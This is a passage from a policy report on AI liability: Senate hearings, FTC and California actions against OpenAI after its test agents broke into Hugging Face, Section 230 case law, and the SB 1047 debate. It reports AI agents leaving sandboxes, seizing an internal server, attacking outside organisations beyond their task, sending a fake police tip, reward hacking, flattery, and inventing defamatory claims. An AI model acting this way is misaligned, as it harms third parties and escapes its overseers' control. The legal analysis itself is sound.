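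Senators at the September 30 hearing heard a case for slowing development itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at 50%. He urged the government to move computing power away from that work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made narrower requests. He wanted companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning, and he wanted evaluations during development and internal use. His proposals would be training rules in the broad sense, but they would not limit capability.

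Most of the Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about losing to China. Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned about the Chinese Communist Party, and Joni Ernst of Iowa said that the United States must keep developing its capabilities. Hawley called agents products and said the people who made them recklessly should be responsible. His explanation may have suited these Republicans better than Kokotajlo's, because a senator can support it and still want American companies to keep building stronger models.

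### Liability in place of new rules

The Trump administration also cited liability, mostly as a reason not to legislate. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, likewise argued that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

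This position works only if existing law makes somebody liable, which Weil doubts. In June, Donald Trump had already signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases involving AI agents. But the order cannot remove prosecutors' need to prove intent. If the administration wants developers to fear lawsuits, Hawley and Murphy's bill would serve that purpose better than current law.

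On September 29, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives at the White House, who signed a set of safety commitments. The document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. Trump called it "morally binding". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Joe Biden, dismissed it as self-regulation, which she called "a proven failure" for big technology companies (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)).

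The accord may have more legal effect than Trump's phrase suggests. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, can act against companies that break such commitments. A company that publicly promises audits and skips them may have deceived its customers. But a promise to behave "safely" is much harder to enforce than a promise to do a particular thing, so the accord's value depends on how precise the controls are.

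On October 9 a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had complained at the hearing that companies did not have to report rogue models, and the group's warning alone does not require them to.

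### Ferguson's hammer

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave the administration's clearest account of who is to blame. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, he said he would resist "anthropomorphizing" AI agents as beings with wills and desires. In many of the cases where companies claimed that agents had broken loose, he said, the records showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He added, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." The quotations are from Bolt (2026), *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*.

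Ferguson's description of the Hugging Face breach is at best half right. OpenAI did instruct its agents to hack something, but it had told them to use only the intended flaw in the test program, and many of them recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. Ferguson's conclusion could still be right. A company may deserve blame for what its agents did even if it told them not to do it, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite.

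Ferguson's hammer comparison still matters for what regulators examine, because someone who blames the person holding a hammer has no reason to ask how the manufacturer made it. In Stone's terms, Ferguson treats the breach as a mechanical story, in which a machine did as people told it. That story directs attention to instructions, permissions and logs, and leaves out the possibility that training had rewarded the agents for breaking rules. The comparison could also favour developers when a customer is using the agent, since the customer would then be the one holding the hammer.

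Ferguson has been fairly consistent about this. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He objected to penalising a developer for the possibility that other people might use a general tool to deceive, and insisted on proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in late 2025. Ferguson also said in Austin that it was too early for new AI laws, because the FTC should first find out whether existing laws are insufficient.

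Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, reportedly covering controls on agents, consumer data and incidents in which agents left their sandboxes. Ferguson's own standard in the Rytr case could make enforcement difficult. The FTC would have to identify a substantial injury or a false statement, and the July breach did limited damage, most of it to another company.

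### The lawsuits against OpenAI

By late September OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. At about the same time, Anthropic warned that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). The warning is useful to investors and customers, and somewhat useful to Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations.

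California's November 16 lawsuit has a better chance of changing how a developer works. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues in a 31-page complaint that OpenAI endangered the public by developing products without suitable safeguards, and that this is a public nuisance, which means conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with a right the whole community shares. Governments traditionally used that doctrine against people who blocked roads or polluted rivers. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to hack anyone, which avoids the main weakness of the hacking statute.

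Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Knowledge of the danger mattered in the California decision, so Bonta says that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures". The May and June misuse of the server is probably his best evidence.

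OpenAI can reply that its agents harmed one company and did not interfere with the public at large. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct increased cybersecurity risks for society as a whole, and that such attacks will become larger and more frequent without outside pressure. A court may be reluctant to treat a risk as a nuisance when most of the feared harm has not happened, although judges sometimes stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt.

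Farrell reports that California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and financial penalties tied to what it earned from the high-risk parts of its business. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. Depending on its wording, the order could cover isolation, monitoring or the conditions for restarting a test after an alert. Iowa's separate count on agent testing could lead to a similar order. These orders would be training rules in the broad sense, and they would bind OpenAI, but not its competitors, without an act of Congress.

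OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state had singled the company out when other major AI firms faced similar challenges. Anthropic's intrusions support his claim about other firms. But OpenAI's breach was much larger, and the state can sue one company without suing the others. His complaint is a better argument for a law covering all AI companies than a defence of OpenAI.

### A gap in Europe's reporting rules

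European law might not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But the act generally applies once a company has placed a model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. Most of the agents ran on the research model, which OpenAI never put on sale.

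The rest of the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, so the duty to report could have applied to that part. But the act counts an incident as serious only if it causes harm such as death, grave damage to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. Copying code and credentials may not qualify, although a leak of personal data might. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within days. Because companies use the code to show that they comply with the act, it may not cover a model outside the act.

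This gives companies some reason to keep a risky model internal. They could use it for months on their own research with fewer duties to European regulators than if they sold it, even though the July breach came from this kind of internal use.

### How liability could change training

Liability could still influence what companies train. Under negligence, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution doesn't pay for accidents that happen anyway, so it has no financial reason to do less of a risky activity. Strict liability gives it that reason by making it pay for those accidents. The economist and lawyer Steven Shavell set out this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

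Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $400 million after paying for all reasonable precautions, but there is a 5% chance that the model's agents will do $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $500 million. Under negligence, the developer would train the model and keep the profit, while the victims would bear the risk. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $100 million, so it would do better to wait until it could make the model safer. The CLAIM Act could therefore discourage some training that the Hawley-Murphy bill would not, although neither limits training.

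The effect on the strongest models would probably be smaller. Companies expect those models to earn far more than $400 million, which would outweigh even large expected damages. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the worst possible attacks would cost it less than they cost everyone else. And a breach such as Hugging Face's causes few losses that victims could claim for. To address this, Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that after a near miss, courts could award punitive damages that reflect how much worse the result might have been. Neither bill appears to provide for such damages.

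Developers facing these laws would presumably start with the cheapest precautions, such as cutting test servers off from the internet and paying people to watch the alerts, and would keep better records. Cohen and colleagues already advise companies to document each decision about safeguards before making it, because a written risk assessment can help defeat a charge of recklessness. Such records might make tests safer or just easier to defend in court.

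## Section 230 and legal immunity for AI developers

Some members of Congress want to make it easier to sue AI developers, while others want to protect them. The best-known American precedent for protecting a young technology industry is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made users, rather than the websites they post on, legally responsible for most online speech. Its main sentence, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI and Liability*, forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". If a restaurant's rival posts a lie about it on a review site, the restaurant can sue the rival but not the site.

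### How the immunity grew

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two court decisions in New York. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review what it carried, was like a bookshop and was not liable for a libel it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a state court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher because it removed offensive posts. Prodigy therefore faced liability for an anonymous accusation of fraud that it had missed, and would have been safer if it had never removed anything. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote the law to end this penalty on moderation.

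A federal appeals court soon made the protection much broader. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number as the contact. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisements, received a flood of abuse and death threats. AOL removed the first advertisement, but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was liable because it had been slow to act after learning of the advertisements, just as a bookshop would be liable if it kept selling a book it knew to be libellous.

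In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997) the court held that Section 230 barred this claim too. It reasoned that if a company were liable for everything it had been told about, it would have to investigate every complaint or delete whatever anyone complained about. Most courts followed the decision, so an American website can usually ignore a complaint about a user's libel without becoming liable. Zeran could sue only the person who had posted the advertisements, and nobody ever identified that person.

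The statute does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. Two other limits matter more for AI.

### Helping to create the content

An "information content provider" includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company loses its immunity for content it helped to create. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website made people looking for a room state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Roommates.com had no immunity for these questions, because a company that "materially contributes" to what makes content unlawful is one of its creators. The company remained immune for whatever users wrote in an open comments box. Losing immunity only allows a case to go ahead, and Roommates.com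 eventually won because the same court decided in 2012 that the housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a flatmate.

Section 230 also does not bar claims that do not depend on publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, after their sons died in a car that had been travelling at more than 110 mph. The app had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed that Snapchat rewarded them for exceeding 100 mph. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents were suing Snap for designing a dangerous product, and their claim did not depend on what any user had posted.

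*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) reached a similar result for a different reason. TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl a video of people choking themselves until they passed out, and she died trying it. The Third Circuit federal appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. Other courts disagree, including a New York appeals court that held in 2025 that recommendation algorithms remain protected editorial work, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

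Design claims have been succeeding more often. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a child's mental health. In April the highest court in Massachusetts rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a similar case, as Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports. The families suing over deaths after chatbot conversations also mostly argue that the product was badly designed.

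### Quoting, summarising, inventing and acting

Suppose a blogger falsely writes that a local builder took a customer's deposit and never started work, and someone then asks an AI system about the builder.

| What the system does | Where the harm comes from | Would Section 230 protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the post and links to it | The blogger | Probably |
| Summarises the post | The blogger, and the model if it adds to the accusation | Unsettled |
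| Invents a conviction for fraud | The model | Probably not |
| Finds the builder's password and deletes the firm's bookings | The agent's action | Almost certainly not |

The quotation is close to an ordinary search result. *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) explains that a person libelled on a blog can sue the blogger but not Google for linking to the post. A court that agreed with *Anderson* might still treat choosing the quotation as the developer's own speech.

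Immunity for a summary may depend on its wording. If the model accurately repeats that one customer lost a deposit, the developer can argue under *Roommates* that the blogger supplied all the unlawful content. If the model writes that the builder "is known for fraud", it has presented a single accusation as the builder's general reputation. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) treats the status of AI summaries as unsettled in the courts.

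If a user asks only for a builder's telephone number and the model adds an invented conviction, the model is the only possible source of the conviction. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) nevertheless argues that generative AI is not exceptional and deserves the same protection as other algorithms that arrange and add to what people write. This argument is more convincing when the user asked for the lie, because the user then supplied its substance. Law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts may end up treating the model and the user as co-creators, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026).

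Cox, who helped write Section 230, thinks it does not cover content ChatGPT creates, Reason reports. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same about chatbots when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, according to GZERO Media. He made the remark while asking about recommendation algorithms, and it is not legally binding. The court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

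Deleting the bookings is not publishing, so the builder's claim would not treat the developer as a publisher or speaker. For the same reason, Section 230 would hardly help OpenAI in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. Developers would need a new law to protect them from liability for what agents do.

### Walters, Starbuck and the defence that AI companies avoid

Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. The suit did not mention Walters. The journalist had a copy of the complaint, soon worked out that ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

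OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the statements were false and that its terms warned users about invented facts, according to Ballard Spahr (2024). In May 2025 the court ruled in OpenAI's favour without a trial. It found that, given the warnings, no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent. Walters had also suffered no loss. The decision comes from a state trial court and concerns an unusually sceptical reader, so it would help OpenAI less in a case where an employer believed ChatGPT and rejected a job applicant.

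The political activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused on July 24 to dismiss his case. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault, and that he first alerted the company in December 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Google did not rely on Section 230. It disputed whether Starbuck had shown damage, whether anyone else had received the statements, and whether it had known they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Under *Zeran*, Starbuck's warnings would have made no difference, but in an ordinary defamation case they could help prove that Google knew the statements were false.

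Some of Starbuck's evidence is weak. The claim that 2,843,917 people saw the falsehoods comes from Google's AI, which Starbuck accuses of making things up. The judge had to assume the allegations were true and left the harder questions about AI and defamation for later.

Character.AI did not plead Section 230 in the Garcia case either, Fortune (2025) reported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* offers the plausible explanation that a company that can win on ordinary grounds has no reason to risk a ruling that it has no immunity. As long as the question stays open, possible immunity may discourage some people from suing.

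Meta has pleaded Section 230 over fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook, and two courts reached different results in March 2026. The *Bouck* court rejected the defence because Meta's AI had allegedly helped write the advertisements. The defence succeeded in *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained about how Meta's algorithms spread similar advertisements. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June because federal securities law overrode their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog.

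As of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 immunity to AI output, according to a Daily Journal article by a lawyer for Starbuck. Amy Miller (2026) notes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that a clearer ruling could come from a lawsuit three Tennessee teenagers filed against xAI in March over sexual images Grok allegedly made from their photographs.

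### Google's summaries in a Munich court

A German court has been more direct, in a case about a Google AI summary. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam". People who ran that search got an AI summary that began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to companies accused of tricking people into subscriptions. None of the web pages listed beside the summary made that connection, and the first one cited did not mention the publisher.

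In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, Google argued that it was only a search engine, which German law requires to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the AI, controlled its algorithms and presented the answer in new words. It added that people can use the internet without AI summaries, and that Google could check a summary against its sources without contacting anyone. If Google had not been responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because no website had made the false claims.

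Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers. The court replied that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and that nothing in the summary indicated that it might be unreliable. In the Georgia case, warnings helped OpenAI win. The publisher did not have to prove fault, as Walters did, because it sought an order to stop rather than damages. The Munich court issued that order, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

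Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that a company is responsible for its AI system's output. The ruling against the Botox clinic supports this, as do earlier decisions in Hamburg and Frankfurt. But on June 1 a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as Google's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's pages, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings may be compatible. The Munich order is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal (Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026)). The judges also did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had already complained.

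Schneier warns that the ruling could be devastating for Google's search summaries. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. His estimate is too high because not every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of that number would be far too many for people to review. Google would have to check summaries against their sources automatically or stop producing them for searches about people and companies. Either would change the product, and Google could keep training stronger models.

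### Bills to deny or grant immunity

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the statute's immunity. Hawley tried to pass it that December without a recorded vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The bill would have settled the case of the invented conviction. Critics thought it was so broad that a website might lose its immunity for users' posts just by adding an AI feature.

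The RISE Act, which the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use AI in their work for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how it trained and tested the model and what instructions it gave the model, and explain the model's known failures to the professionals. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or fraudulently. The bill resembles an American rule that a drug maker that properly warns the doctor has usually met its duty to warn the patient. The protection would not cover harm to a teenager talking to ChatGPT at home, because no professional stands between the developer and the teenager. Congress has not passed the bill.

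The Illinois bill SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, went further. It would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage, unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) cites a Wired report that experts considered it more extreme than anything OpenAI had backed before. To qualify for protection, developers also had to publish safety protocols and transparency reports. They could meet these conditions by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency (BillTrack50).

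Under the threshold, a developer whose carelessness killed ten people could have had to pay their families, but would have owed nothing if the same carelessness had killed 200. The shield also extended beyond misuse by customers, so it could have covered a disaster caused by an agent acting against its instructions.

Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that OpenAI's bill, SB 3444, was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable for certain harms to children. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) showed OpenAI's bill still in the committee it reached on February 18. By July, Illinois had enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

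The federal government could also limit developers' liability by overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Congress has since considered several drafts that would override state rules but has enacted none.

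A federal law that overrides state AI laws would not necessarily make developers immune from lawsuits. Most people injured by a product sue under negligence and product liability rules that state judges developed, and a federal law that canceled only state AI statutes would not block those lawsuits. If Congress also overrode the judge-made rules and put nothing in their place, injured people might be able to sue only the user.

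### Did Section 230 work?

Supporters credit Section 230 with letting websites publish what millions of strangers write without checking it first. The benefit came partly from winning lawsuits early, because a small forum may be unable to afford a trial even if it would win. That is why the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected when the Ninth Circuit ruled in August 2026 that companies denied immunity cannot appeal immediately (EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026)). Supporters also think it fair that the person who wrote a libel should pay for it.

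Critics reply that the immunity removed a reason to design safely, as *Herrick v. Grindr* illustrates. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app, and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick said the company ignored about 100 complaints. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of nearly all his claims, largely because of Section 230. The former boyfriend was the main wrongdoer and later went to prison, but Grindr was the only company that could have blocked the profiles quickly.

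It is hard to tell how much of the internet industry's growth came from Section 230. From 2000, European law generally protected websites only until they learned of illegal content. Europe produced fewer large platforms, but it also had less venture capital and many separate national markets. More recently, chatbots spread very quickly without any court granting their developers immunity, which weakens the claim that the AI industry needs immunity to grow.

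The fairness argument depends on there being a wrongdoer. A user who deliberately gets past reasonable safeguards is one, and the law professor Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding the company liable in that case. An immunity limited to such cases would make some sense. But if a model invents a criminal conviction for someone, or an agent breaks into a company without being told to, immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Schneier adds that companies would have a reason to replace human staff with AI if that also relieved them of responsibility for mistakes.

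Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, proposes shielding ordinary users, rather than developers, from negligence claims over what an AI system does. Users who act recklessly or intend harm would remain liable. Because developers earn the profits, he expects this to encourage them to filter out careless uses.

### The law that shields gun makers

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 is a closer precedent for protecting developers from liability for their users' crimes. Starting in 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and other American cities sued gun makers over the cost of shootings. Congress responded by barring most civil suits against makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue a company that knowingly breaks a law on selling or marketing guns. They can also sue over a defective gun, but generally not if someone fired it deliberately while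 committing a crime.

The marketing exception allowed families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 to sue Remington, which made the rifle. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But gun makers' immunity remains strong. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit accusing American gun makers of helping traffickers supply its drug cartels.

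There is some evidence that the lawsuits had been pushing companies towards safer products. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, facing suits by many cities, agreed with the federal government to fit its guns with locks and to develop guns that only their owners could fire. Gun owners boycotted the company, and the agreement had ceased to have any practical effect well before 2005, so the shield did not cause its failure. But the shield removed most of the pressure that might have led to another such agreement.

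A similar law for AI would protect the developer in the hospital shutdown if a thief had hijacked the agent, but not if the agent had bypassed the approval step on its own, because then no user would have committed a crime. The Illinois bill did not require a crime by a user, but it would not have applied to a shutdown that killed only two people.

Even for crimes by users, developers that run a model on their own servers have a weaker case for immunity than gun makers do. Smith & Wesson cannot see what a buyer does with a pistol or disable it remotely, whereas Anthropic could watch the hackers using Claude and ban them. A developer that publishes a model's weights is more like a gun maker, but this kind of immunity would remove most of its legal reason to be careful about publishing them.

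## California's dispute over regulating models or their uses

Well before OpenAI backed a liability shield in Illinois, California's legislature took the opposite approach by passing Senate Bill 1047. The bill, by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have placed duties on the companies that train the most expensive models, starting before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Much of the fight was over whether the law should bind the companies that train powerful models or the people and businesses that use them harmfully. Legislators have since answered that question in several ways.

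### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Below those thresholds, the original developer stayed responsible for altered copies.

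Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to shut everything down, including the training run. It also had to publish a safety protocol, with some redactions allowed, explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The tests were for "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale by a model acting with little supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

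After training, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, add safeguards and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model, or used it for anything except training and "reasonable evaluation", while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly independent audit.

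The liability clause let the state attorney general sue. If a violation caused a death, an injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would be $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages and punitive damages. The standard was reasonable care, as in negligence. Developers' standard terms pass most other losses to customers, but developers could not use contracts to pass on this liability.

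If OpenAI's models were over the threshold, the bill might have mattered in the summer of 2026. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal server in late June arguably met that definition, so a report would have been due more than a week before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that it was conducting a reasonable evaluation, which the bill exempted from its ban on risky use, but the exemption did not remove the duty to secure the model.

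### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

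The first objection suggests that the bill was too narrow, and the second that it was too broad. Both can be right only if model size is the wrong thing to measure, which was roughly Newsom's view. But his preferred alternative, a law regulating high-risk deployment, would not apply to a dangerous small model until somebody deployed it. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing.

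In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom found the bill too narrow, and pointed to the heavy lobbying. Axios reported in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had raised $230 million, also opposed it. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom then chose Li to lead a group working on new safeguards.

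### The case for regulating uses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this side its best argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main premise is that harm depends on context the model lacks. A phishing email may just say that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model doesn't have. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners.

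They add that general tools serve good and bad ends, and compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur who campaigned against SB 1047, made the industry's version of this argument. He pointed out that an electric motor can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that if motor makers were liable for the bombs, they would stop making useful motors. The last premise, that a developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do, follows from this.

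The cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly support the premise that harm depends on context when someone intends the harm. The hackers who used Claude made much the same requests as a company testing its own network would. Grok's image model did far more damage on X than similar technology did elsewhere, because X published the results.

The premise works less well for harm that no user intends. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o to flatter people, the model did so wherever it was used. Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this limit, writing that their essay was mainly about misuse and applied less strongly to accidents and to "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. OpenAI's agents were attempting something very similar when they attacked Hugging Face. The breach therefore counts against people who use the essay's title as a reason to leave developers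 alone, though it doesn't refute the essay itself. A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more sensibly that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product around it.

The premise about general tools is now even more clearly true. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them. But that doesn't mean developers should have no duties, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers, unlike a motor maker, can watch how customers use it. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point themselves and proposed monitoring and reporting standards for anyone who hosts a model, since misuse is easier to spot in an account's whole history than in a single request. Anthropic's discovery of the espionage campaign suggests they were right, and such standards would often apply to developers.

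No developer can foresee every use, but warnings preceded several of the harms in these cases, including the Grok images and the Hugging Face breach.

Legislators who write rules for each use also have to predict the uses, usually with less expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments when AI materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. The bill defined such decisions so broadly that a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. A law meant to spare developers could therefore burden far more businesses than SB 1047 would have.

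### The case for regulating models

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), researchers from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities then spread. Supporters of SB 1047 could add that only a few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could supervise them all, and that a model can do harm before its developer deploys it.

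Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten companies in the United States build frontier models, so a rule for those companies is still practical. But it would cover the newest capabilities only for a while, because the best open-weight models are only months behind at hacking, and some come from Chinese companies that a Californian regulator would struggle to supervise.

Mythos Preview is good evidence that capabilities can arrive before anyone knows how people will use them. Anthropic learned what the model could do by testing it before any customer had it, so a law about uses would have had nothing to regulate yet. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected developers to avoid building strong tests of hacking ability, because a company that found a danger would have to admit it was releasing the model anyway. Anthropic instead found the danger, announced it and withheld the model, though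 no law guarantees that the next developer will do the same.

Good evidence shows that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models after release, including the models used to make the nudified pictures on 4chan. But those small image models would have fallen far below SB 1047's thresholds, so Newsom's complaint about small models was correct in this case.

In 2024, harm from a model before its deployment was mostly hypothetical. Since then, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into other organisations during tests. A law about uses could cover such cases only if it counted the developer's own tests as a use. The premise that models can cause harm before deployment is now the best supported on either side, although it justifies rules for safe testing more directly than limits on capability.

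A weaker part of the case is the use of computing power to decide which models to regulate. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which gave better answers when it used more computing time on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Caputo (2025) went further, arguing that rules tied to the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, were losing their justification because progress from scaling up pretraining was ending.

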